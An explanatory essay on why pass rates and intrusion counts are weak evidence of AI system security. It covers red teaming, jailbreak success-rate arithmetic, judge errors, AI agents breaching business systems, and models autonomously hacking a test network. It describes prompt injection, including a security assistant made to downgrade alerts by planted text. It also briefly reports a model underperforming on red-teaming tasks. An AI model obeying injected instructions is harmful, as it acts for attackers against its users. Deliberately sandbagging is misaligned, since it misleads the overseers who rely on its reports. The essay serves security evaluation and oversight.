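# Penetration test pass rates and intrusion-attempt counts as measures of an AI system's security

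## The two numbers and the systems they describe

Companies that build or run AI systems often give two kinds of figure as evidence that the systems are secure. The first is a pass rate. The company, or a firm it hires, stages attacks on the system and reports the share that the defences stopped. The second is a count of intrusion attempts. The company uses monitoring tools to look for attempts to break into or misuse the system, and reports how many it detected or blocked. Both practices come from ordinary computer security. The regulators, auditors and board members who receive the figures have to decide what they are evidence of.

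In an invented example, a provider sells access to an AI model over the internet. Its quarterly report to a regulator says that 98% of 500 simulated attacks failed and that it stopped 1.2 million intrusion attempts. That means 490 simulated attacks failed, 10 succeeded, and the provider stopped roughly 13,000 intrusion attempts a day. It is hard to tell from these figures what the attackers, simulated or real, were trying to reach.

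### How a penetration test works

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on a system, within an agreed scope and time, to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The British government's skills guidance, under *Penetration testing*, describes it as an attempt to breach "some or all" of a system's security with an adversary's tools. If the test covers only some of the system's security, the client has a say in which part.

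*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes the procedure. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes much of the guidance in this field. Before any testing, the client and the testers settle the goals, obtain management's approval and write the rules of engagement. This document names the people involved, when and from where they may work, the tools they may use, and what everyone does if something breaks or a real attacker appears during the test. It also lists the target systems and includes an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must not touch. The exclude list may be the most informative page for anyone who reads the results later, because if the servers that hold the model are on it, the test produced no evidence about them.

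Next the testers gather information about the target, such as network addresses, staff names and software versions, and compare it with databases of known weaknesses. Then they attack. A successful attack confirms a weakness that a scanning tool could only flag as possible. Each success usually gives the testers a little more access or knowledge, and rarely control of the whole system, so they gather information from their new position and attack again. Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would.

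The testers then report the weaknesses they found, with a risk rating and advice on repair. The organisation tries each fix on a test copy, gets approval for the change, installs it on the live system and checks that it worked. One way to check is a retest, but Scarfone and colleagues say this confirms the repair only if the testers repeat the original test exactly.

A percentage is a poor summary of this procedure. Suppose a tester tries 50 ways into a network, fails at 49 and takes over an administrator's account with the last. By one way of counting, 98% of the attacks failed, but the tester controls the network. The useful results are the description of the fiftieth route and the repair that closes it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves testing firms under a scheme called CHECK. Its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) similarly urges customers to treat a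 test as a tool for improving security and not as a "tick-box exercise". The guide also lists duties for the customer, including providing network diagrams and agreeing a realistic amount of time for the test. Neglecting either duty weakens the test and may well make the result look better.

### How red teaming a model differs

In red teaming, people or programs simulate an attack in pursuit of an adversary's goal. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using teams to test the security of classified systems. This older kind of red team may send staff fake emails or talk its way into a building, and it also tests whether the defenders notice.

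For AI models, the term now also covers attempts to elicit behaviour that the developer has forbidden. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is broad enough to include both meanings. Practitioners disagree about what the activity is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that do this testing under contract described it as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance.

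In a typical exercise the testers pick a forbidden result, such as working malicious code. They write or generate prompts meant to produce it, send them to the model, and pass each response to a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats the judge as a function J that takes a response R and a prompt P and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the testers send n prompts, one each, the attack success rate is the average of the judge's verdicts:

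attack success rate = (J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)) / n

If 10 of 500 prompts succeed, the attack success rate is 2% and the pass rate is 98%. A percentage suits this kind of test because testers can easily send hundreds of prompts. Five hundred simulated attacks therefore look more like prompt testing than manual penetration testing, which Scarfone and colleagues call labour-intensive and think an organisation may need only once a year. But the provider could also have run 500 scripted attacks against its own network, and it has not told the regulator which kind of test it ran.

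Developers can often remove an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them. Researchers had worked on that problem for over a decade with little progress. Ordinary computing has some unpatchable flaws too, and they cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Still, a developer who blocks the ten successful prompts has probably not removed the weakness behind them. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a single refusal on a retest is weak evidence of a fix.

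### Two things to attack

An attacker can target an AI system's infrastructure or the model's behaviour. The infrastructure includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the accounts of staff and customers, the provider's internal systems, and the suppliers whose software and services the provider depends on. Attacks on it use familiar methods, such as stealing passwords, exploiting misconfigured servers and compromising software.

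Attacks on behaviour go through channels that the provider has deliberately left open:

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker. It matters most for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions.
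- In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries through the public interface and uses the answers to build a copy of the model.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses an AI assistant to sort security alerts, look up threats and recommend how serious each case is. An attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant will later retrieve, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. If the assistant treats that content as instructions rather than evidence, it may mark a serious incident as minor and never pass it to a human analyst. A test that checked only for unauthorised access would record no breach. The paper proposes counting such a case as a penetration, but only if there is a stated attacker, a feasible route and a violated purpose, which excludes ordinary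 model errors.

The reverse is also possible. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that hackers can get around the developer's controls by stealing the model itself. For example, a thief could use an employee's password to copy the weights without ever sending the model a prompt.

The provider's 98% is evidence about one target at most. If the 500 attacks were prompts, the figure is evidence about how often the model refuses, and the regulator can infer nothing from it about whether an outsider could copy the weights. If they were attacks on servers, the regulator can infer nothing about jailbreaks, which come through a valid login. The 1.2 million is similarly unclear, since it could count blocked network connections, blocked prompts, or both. Extraction is easy to confuse with theft of the weights because the loss is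 similar, but every query may come from a paying customer, so a test of the network's outer defences could miss it entirely. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists the removal of models "through AI system endpoints", the interfaces that outsiders use, among common security concerns.

AI red teams and cyber red teams have also tested different targets. Sinha and colleagues present a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none reported scanning a system or exploiting conventional software. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two communities to merge because real attackers take whichever path is easiest. Others want to keep them separate, with their own channels for reporting flaws, because they think AI is fundamentally different from other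 software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on it.

The case for testing whole systems seems stronger, if only because attacks can cross from one target to the other. For example, a prompt injection can exploit the model's behaviour to make an agent send out confidential files, which is a data breach. But testing the targets together does not justify reporting the results as a single percentage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies and still lists deliberate misuse and information security as separate categories of risk. A regulator can reasonably ask for results that are separated in the same way.

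### Attempts, alerts and incidents

The provider's second figure depends on terms that people use loosely. An alert is a signal from a monitoring tool. It may reflect an attack, a failed attempt or something harmless, such as an employee forgetting a password. An intrusion attempt is a real event that meets the operator's own definition of someone trying to get into or misuse the system. An incident is an event in which someone breached security or harmed the service. According to a handbook published by Packt, NIST starts from a broader term, "event", which it defines as any observable occurrence in a system or network.

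If an attacker guesses a thousand passwords, one operator might therefore record a thousand alerts, one attempt and no incident, while another might record a thousand attempts. Penetration tests can also set off the same alarms as real attacks. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to log every step, partly so that the organisation can separate the testers' actions from those of real attackers. Without that log, the provider could count some of its simulated attacks as real ones.

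A stopped attempt is by definition not an incident, so a provider that reports 1.2 million stopped attempts may have had no incidents last quarter or several. The count also leaves out what happens after a defence fails. NIST distinguishes security from resilience, which is a system's ability to return to normal after something unexpectedly goes wrong. Security includes resilience, along with the means to avoid attacks, protect against them, respond to them and recover from them. The boundary is not exact, because NIST also says that resilience covers unexpected use of a model as well as hostile use. The distinction matters to a regulator because a provider might stop nearly every attack and still need three weeks to restore service after the one that got through.

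NIST's suggested measures, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, reflect a broader idea of security than the provider's two figures. They include red-teaming activities and the rate of anomalous events, which are closely related to those figures, as well as down-time, response times and the time an attacker needs to bypass a defence. The provider has not reported any of the last three.

### Four questions for any security figure

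Officials understandably want the two numbers, and some laws and standards now call for similar figures. They are easy to report because the provider's tools and testers already generate them. They also look objective and seem to allow comparison between companies or from one quarter to the next. Comparison is the weakest of these reasons, because AI systems change so often that, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Two providers may also have measured different things. Readers need the answers to four questions before they compare security figures.

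A provider may count a prompt, a scripted probe or a month's work by a team as one "attack", and it may define "failed" in several ways. Even a well-defined rate can make a poor product look good, because a defence that stops an AI agent from acting at all would score well. *MetaPermit* (2026), which proposes access controls for AI agents, therefore reports the attack success rate next to the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes.

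The 98% pass rate is based on 500 attacks, but the regulator does not know how they were chosen. The intrusion-attempt count of 1.2 million has no denominator. The provider has not disclosed how many attempts got through or how much traffic it examined, and it cannot count the attempts it never noticed.

Both numbers depend on who does the counting. A provider that designs the attacks, runs them and judges the outcomes is "checking [its] own homework", as Brundage and colleagues put it. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of this, given how it has gone in other industries. The provider's staff also decide which events count as intrusion attempts.

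Interpreting either number also requires a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same defence can do well against one combination of these and badly against another. If a system holds off 490 attacks from strangers who know nothing about it, that is weak evidence that it would hold off an insider with a valid account. The count of attempts may add one for an automated scan of every address on the internet and just one for a break-in planned for months against this one provider.

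## Who tested what, and how hard they tried

Penetration testers work under a contract, with a fixed number of days and a list of permitted targets, while real attackers have no such limits. To interpret the provider's 98% figure, a reader therefore needs to know how closely the testers resembled the attackers in the threat model. Most of this information is in the contract and the rules of engagement, and a regulator can ask for both.

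### What a test can assure

The NCSC has described the purpose of a penetration test in two ways. Its *CHECK penetration testing* compares a test to a health check at the doctor's and calls it a great way to find vulnerabilities before an attacker does harm. The agency's fuller statement, which appears in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, more modestly describes a test as a way to gain assurance in an organisation's own processes for finding and managing vulnerabilities, "not as a primary method for identifying vulnerabilities". It likens a test to a financial audit, in which outside auditors check that the processes a finance team uses to track money every day are good enough. The Hacker News' *Beware the Hidden Costs of Pen Testing* (2025) also credits this comparison to the NCSC.

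The audit comparison is the better baseline for judging a pass rate. Auditors who find a missing invoice care more about why the finance team missed it than about the invoice itself. If testers break in through a flaw that the provider's staff had already found and scheduled for repair, the provider's routine is working, if slowly, but if they break in through ten flaws that nobody at the provider knew about, the routine is failing and there are probably more. The pass rate is 98% in either case, so the regulator can ask, for each of the 10 successful attacks, whether the provider already knew of the weakness.

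For the same reason, testers deliver a ranked list of findings as well as, or instead of, a grade. The client can use the ranking to decide what to repair first. The findings also depend less than a grade does on the terms of the test. If testers with no inside knowledge copied a customer database in two days, an attacker could have done it too. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it might have worked with another week or a better tester. The provider's pass rate summarises 490 failed attacks, so it depends heavily on terms that the provider has not disclosed.

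### The terms of the test

The scope of a penetration test sets which systems the testers may attack and how. The British government's guidance for public services, *Penetration testing*, tells teams to agree with their security and legal staff when a test will happen, whether it should cover weaknesses related to staff, and whether outside suppliers have given permission. Each of these decisions can rule out a route that real attackers use. Testers won't send fake emails to see who gives up a password if staff are out of scope, or attack the payroll software if its supplier hasn't given permission.

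Clients often have good reasons to exclude systems from a test, since a careless test can take down a live service or damage data. Exclusions can also move the pass rate in either direction, because a client may exclude a strong system as easily as a weak one. But a provider that knows its weak parts has an incentive to exclude them. The UK Health Security Agency's standard, also called *Penetration testing*, requires teams to set the scope by the system's risk and the sensitivity of its data. By that standard, an AI provider that let testers attack its marketing website but kept them away from the model weights would need to justify that scope. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation.

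The agency's standard also recommends test environments that closely match the live system. Testers can attack a copy freely, but a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that make live systems vulnerable. A flaw in the copy is still worth knowing about. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, spent two weeks using such models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for flaws. It found several, including a previously unnoticed cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

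Access is what the client gives the testers at the start. In a "black box" test, they get only what an outsider could learn. In a "grey box" test, they get some help, such as network diagrams or an ordinary user's login. In a "white box" test, they get full documentation and source code. For a model, the rough equivalents are the public chat window, a test account with some filters switched off, and the weights.

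Testers with source code usually find more flaws per day than black-box testers, so the same system tends to get a lower pass rate. A 98% pass rate against testers with full access is therefore better evidence of security than 98% against testers with none. Board members sometimes regard this access as cheating, because real attackers have to do without it. But a black-box tester may spend most of a two-week contract learning things that a patient attacker could learn over a year, and then run out of time.

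According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers grant more access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The near-term goal they set for the companies with the most advanced models is the second level, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word.

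A test's length usually depends on the budget. PTP (2024), a testing firm, sets its price by the number of days the work requires. Testers find the easy flaws early, so a second week normally yields less than the first. But if they found their most serious flaw on the last afternoon, there were probably more flaws they didn't have time to find.

Skill is harder to check, because a clean report can result from either a weak tester or a strong system. Turner reports for the technology news site DIGIT that the NCSC has warned that testers without experience of industrial systems can overlook flaws specific to those systems. The same problem seems likely with AI. A good network tester may never have written a prompt injection, and someone good at jailbreaks may not know what to do with a stolen cloud account. The regulator can ask what the team has found on comparable systems and, separately,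 who pays it.

No hired team fully matches a hostile state. An intelligence service can prepare for years and save up flaws that nobody else knows about. It can also recruit or threaten an employee, or tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre. Testers could not lawfully do most of this, and few clients would want them to. They can simulate parts of it, for example by starting with access to an employee's account and seeing how far they get. If a provider reports that its system withstood a simulated state attack, the regulator should find out which parts the testers simulated.

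The pass rate also depends on whether the defenders knew about the test. In MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, a procedure from the British housing and local government ministry, the client notifies service providers in advance and is advised to meet the lead tester and the security team at the end of each day. This is a sensible way to find and fix flaws, but a poor way to learn whether the security team would notice an intruder, since the team knows that one is coming. Warned defenders may watch more closely than usual and stop attacks that would normally work. They may also let the testers through so that the work can proceed, which lowers the pass rate.

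A client that wants to test its defenders needs an exercise that few of its staff know about. The NCSC's *Adversary simulation* describes such red teaming as a test of an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The agency now runs a scheme of approved providers for it, aimed at critical organisations. If the security team was on a daily call with the testers during the provider's 500 attacks, the 98% figure is evidence only about prevention.

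### Getting in, or changing what the system does

A penetration test with a broad scope can still define success too narrowly. Testers have traditionally looked for unauthorised access or control. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, whose security assistant misjudged an alert after reading planted text, argued in July 2026 that testers of systems containing AI must also check whether an attacker can change what the system does.

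The argument adds a third layer above infrastructure and behaviour: the objectives the behaviour is meant to serve, such as sorting security alerts accurately. In ordinary software, developers write most of the behaviour into the code, so a tester who gains control of a server or database can usually work out how that affects the objectives. A learned model's behaviour also depends on what it reads, so knowing who controls the servers is no longer enough to tell whether the system meets its objectives.

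Computer security has an older name for one version of this problem, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. An AI agent with permission to send email could become one.

On this view, the testers and the client must agree before the test on what the system is for and what would count as failure. The testers then try to cause that failure through anything the model reads, as well as through the servers. They must also report how often each attack worked and under what conditions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues keep the traditional test as part of this, and expect a break-in to remain the most important route in many systems.

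The paper illustrates the proposal with a worked example and does not test it in an experiment, but the central point seems right. The harder problem is who writes the objectives. An objective such as "accurate sorting of alerts" does not specify how many misjudged alerts count as a failure, and a provider that writes its objectives narrowly will record fewer penetrations. The regulator should ask to see the objectives, and the date the provider fixed them, before it looks at the results.

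### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents came in through third-party software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that, by Cathedral's account, they exploited vulnerabilities in business software Anthropic was using. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

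According to Abdullahi, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws within set limits. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of the news coverage, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed the access the same day.

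The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on how serious it was and whether Cathedral had permission. The question of permission has little bearing on the security evidence, since the route worked either way. Both sides also have an interest in their own accounts. The 12-hour figure comes from a startup with a product to promote, and the claim of early detection comes from the company that suffered the intrusion. Detecting "some of the activity" is also consistent with missing a good deal of it.

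Whether a penetration test would have found this route depends on its scope:

- Red teaming of Claude would have missed it. The agents came in through business software, and a model that refused every harmful request would not have stopped them.
- A test confined to the servers that hold the weights would probably have missed it too. It might have produced an excellent pass rate, and an accurate one, given that Anthropic says the weights were untouched.
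- A test of the company's outer network would have found the route only if the business software was on the target list. Companies often rent such software from a supplier that runs it on its own machines, and the client cannot authorise an attack on those alone. MHCLG notes that the big cloud hosts Amazon and Microsoft mostly do not require advance permission for tests of a customer's own applications. That does not extend to every supplier of sales or payroll software.
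- An adversary simulation with a goal such as "reach the salary records" could have covered it, provided that the suppliers agreed. The testers would have been free to look for the easiest way in, as Cathedral's agents apparently were.

If a supplier refuses, the client can still give the testers a login to the supplier's software, have them treat it as stolen, and see what they can reach in the client's own systems. This measures the damage if the supplier's defences fail, though it doesn't test those defences.

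The invented provider may well have a similar gap. Its regulator could ask how many of the 500 attacks began in a supplier's software. If none did, the 98% figure doesn't show whether an attacker could get in that way.

### How a result ages

Even a well-scoped test by skilled testers shows only how a system holds up against the attackers of the day. A clear example is Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with advice from the NCSC and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

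The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy test in every completed run, without human help. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median cost of a success was about $168, which is probably less than a human tester charges for a day. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

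If a company had owned this network and tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, it could have reported a pass rate of 100%. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pass rate for the unchanged network would have been 0%. The 100% would also have depended on effort, because AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

Several features of the exercise limit what it implies for real companies. AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions may refuse to do the same work. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, though no passwords, so in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. The result is better evidence of what an attacker can do once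 inside than of whether an attacker can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

The trend is harder to dismiss than the single result. In the spring, AISI's leading test was an easier range called The Last Ones. It required a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No earlier model had completed it.

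It is less clear how quickly criminals get the same abilities. They can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the later gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A provider that relies on the delay can probably expect it to last months rather than years.

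So far, real attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do familiar things faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that they were faster, more persistent and less expensive to carry out. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new. A test that covered known weaknesses thoroughly in the spring may therefore still be useful, if the provider has kept up with repairs. Its assumption about how much effort an attacker will spend on one target goes out of date fastest. A minor company could once hope that nobody would spend a week of skilled work attacking it, but that work is becoming less expensive.

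Defenders can buy the same attention, and many will hire AI testers. OpenAI has found a model underperforming on red-teaming tasks, so a clean report from an AI tester needs evidence of effort, such as proof that the tester found flaws planted in the system.

These test results go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions fail. They would combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident. For a pass rate, this means recording the system's version, the test date, and the people or models that attacked the system. If a much stronger attacking model becomes available, the system should then be retested, even if the provider has not changed it.

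## What a pass rate counts

The provider in the example reports that 98% of its simulated attacks failed. Even if a regulator knows who ran the tests and on what terms, they can't interpret that percentage without knowing what the provider counted as one attack and how it decided that an attack had failed. Different choices can change the rate from nearly 100% to zero for the same system and test.

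### Units

Companies report test results in at least four units. They may count individual test cases, such as prompts or scripted probes. They may count whole systems, and pass each one in which the testers found no critical weakness. They may count exercises, and pass those in which the attackers missed their objective. Or they may count how many findings from an earlier test the staff had fixed by the retest.

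Suppose that testers try 200 test cases on a company's ten systems, with the objective of taking over a server that holds customer data. One test case gives them full control of that server. They also report 11 lesser weaknesses. By the retest the company has fixed all 11, but the critical weakness is still open. The company could report any of these pass rates:

| Unit | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
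| Test cases resisted | 199 of 200 | 99.5% |
| Findings fixed on retest | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Systems with no critical finding | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Exercises in which the attacker missed the objective | 0 of 1 | 0% |

All four are accurate. The 99.5% is the easiest to inflate, because adding 200 attacks that could not succeed would raise it to 99.75%. The count of systems depends on how the company divides its systems and on who decides which weaknesses are critical. The fix rate measures repair work, and here the only finding still open is the one that matters. The exercise result is closest to what an attacker cares about, although it comes from a single trial. A regulator who can have only one of the four should probably ask for the exercise result, with an account of how the testers got in.

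The choice of unit changes the pass rate just as much in real data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 AI models acting as agents. The aim was to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and then choose whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The pass rate was therefore 96.8% by attempt, 87.2% by submission and zero by model, since participants succeeded against all 13 models.

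The organisers divided by attempts to get their published attack success rates, which ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most resistant model had a pass rate of 99.5%, and people still found attacks that worked on it. Counting attempts makes the models look more secure, because attempts include drafts that participants abandoned and no judge scored. Counting only submissions may make the models look less secure than they are, since participants had presumably dropped most of their obvious failures before submitting. In most scenarios, an agent that carried out the harmful action but admitted it to the user counted as having resisted the attack. A company that cares about the action itself would want to count those cases as successful attacks.

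### Attempts and goals

For AI models, the most confusing choice is whether to count attempts or goals. A goal is the forbidden result the attacker wants, such as a guide to building a phishing website, and a tester may make many attempts at each one. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines the attack success rate as a percentage of attacks. But *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the paper that supplied the formula for this rate, points out that published rates usually give the share of goals that attackers achieved.

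*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three ways researchers calculate the rate. One averages over all attempts at each goal. Another counts a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds, and a third does so if any of several variants of the attack succeeds.

The provider's 500 attacks might have been ten attempts at each of 50 goals. With 10 successes, the pass rate by attempt is 98% however the successes are spread across the goals. If they all came from the same goal, the attackers achieved one goal in 50, and the pass rate by goal is also 98%. If each came from a different goal, they achieved 10 in 50, and the pass rate by goal is 80%. Under both rates, an insulting poem counts as much as working malicious code unless the testers weight the results by harm.

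### Comparing two rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft try to establish when two attack success rates can be compared. They start from the premise that a success rate is an estimate, and that people who quote one rarely specify what it estimates.

On one account, an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. The threat model consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make and how often), and a set of conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information. Testers can't observe the probability directly, so they run a limited number of attacks, using a list of prompts to stand in for the distribution of goals and a judge to stand in for the criterion.

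Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that AI researchers often make comparisons that fail the first condition, and they illustrate the problem with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients they had enrolled.

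Huang and colleagues, for example, compared their own jailbreak method with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and adjusts it step by step until the model is likely to comply. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on each prompt, then sampled and judged one response to the final version.

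Their own method keeps the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, for 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and they judged that one.

So the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 0.89 estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 does. If each response has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in K responses is:

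1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 0.98. A prompt that works one time in a hundred would therefore almost always count as a success under the second measure and almost never under the first. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have judged 392 of the 500 versions GCG produced along the way. They show only that we can't tell from the published numbers whether GCG would have won.

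They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. They took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. With 50 responses per prompt, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the comparison had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. The two groups used different judges, so their results are only loosely comparable.

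These results are evidence of a fault in the measurement, and the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers to the same prompt vary. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the results don't show how easily anyone can jailbreak a current model.

Converting one kind of rate into the other also requires data on each goal. Suppose that half of the prompts succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do. The single-response rate is 20%, and an attacker who samples 49 responses per prompt will achieve about half of the goals. If every prompt succeeds 20% of the time instead, the single-response rate is the same, but the attacker will achieve almost all of the goals. Similarly, in the Microsoft experiments on the 13B model, the best-of-49 rate climbed as the researchers made the answers more random, while the single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. More prompts had gone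 from no chance of success to a small one.

Someone promoting a new attack benefits from counting the best of many responses, while a provider benefits from counting single attempts. A regulator should therefore probably assume that the 98% is a single-attempt rate unless the provider states otherwise.

The second condition, valid measurement, can fail because of the prompts. Chu and colleagues meant their 160 prompts to break the usage policies of large AI providers, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of those successes were probably answers to acceptable questions.

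A provider's own list is more likely to be too easy, with requests so blatant that almost any model would refuse them. The regulator can check this fairly easily by reading a random sample of the prompts. Differences in pass rate between categories also need caution, since nobody has matched the difficulty of, say, the prompts on crime and those on hate speech.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real success or record a failed attack as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly records as successes. If a is the true success rate, the rate that testers should expect to report is:

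expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe models, on each of which half of all attacks succeed. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it tends to miss successes on the first model, giving a reported rate of 0.46, and to raise false alarms on the second, giving 0.60. (These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.) Anyone comparing the two reported rates would conclude that the second model was less safe.

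The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking in practice. The paper cites a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as a secure provider hopes they are. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. The expected measured rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2.9%. In 500 attacks, the judge would correctly flag four or five successes and add about ten false ones. More than two-thirds of the recorded successes would be false, even though the judge classifies about 98% of attacks correctly.

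If no attack had succeeded, this judge would still be expected to report a success rate of 2%, so all 10 of the provider's recorded successes could be false alarms. But if the judge raised no false alarms and missed half of the real successes, the same 10 would imply about 20 real ones. Misses make the provider's system look more secure than it is. They are harder to find than false alarms because someone has to reread many of the 490 recorded failures, whereas rechecking the 10 successes takes an afternoon.

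Real judges often do worse than the one in this example. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges from recent research on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge, JADES, divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9% in the other.

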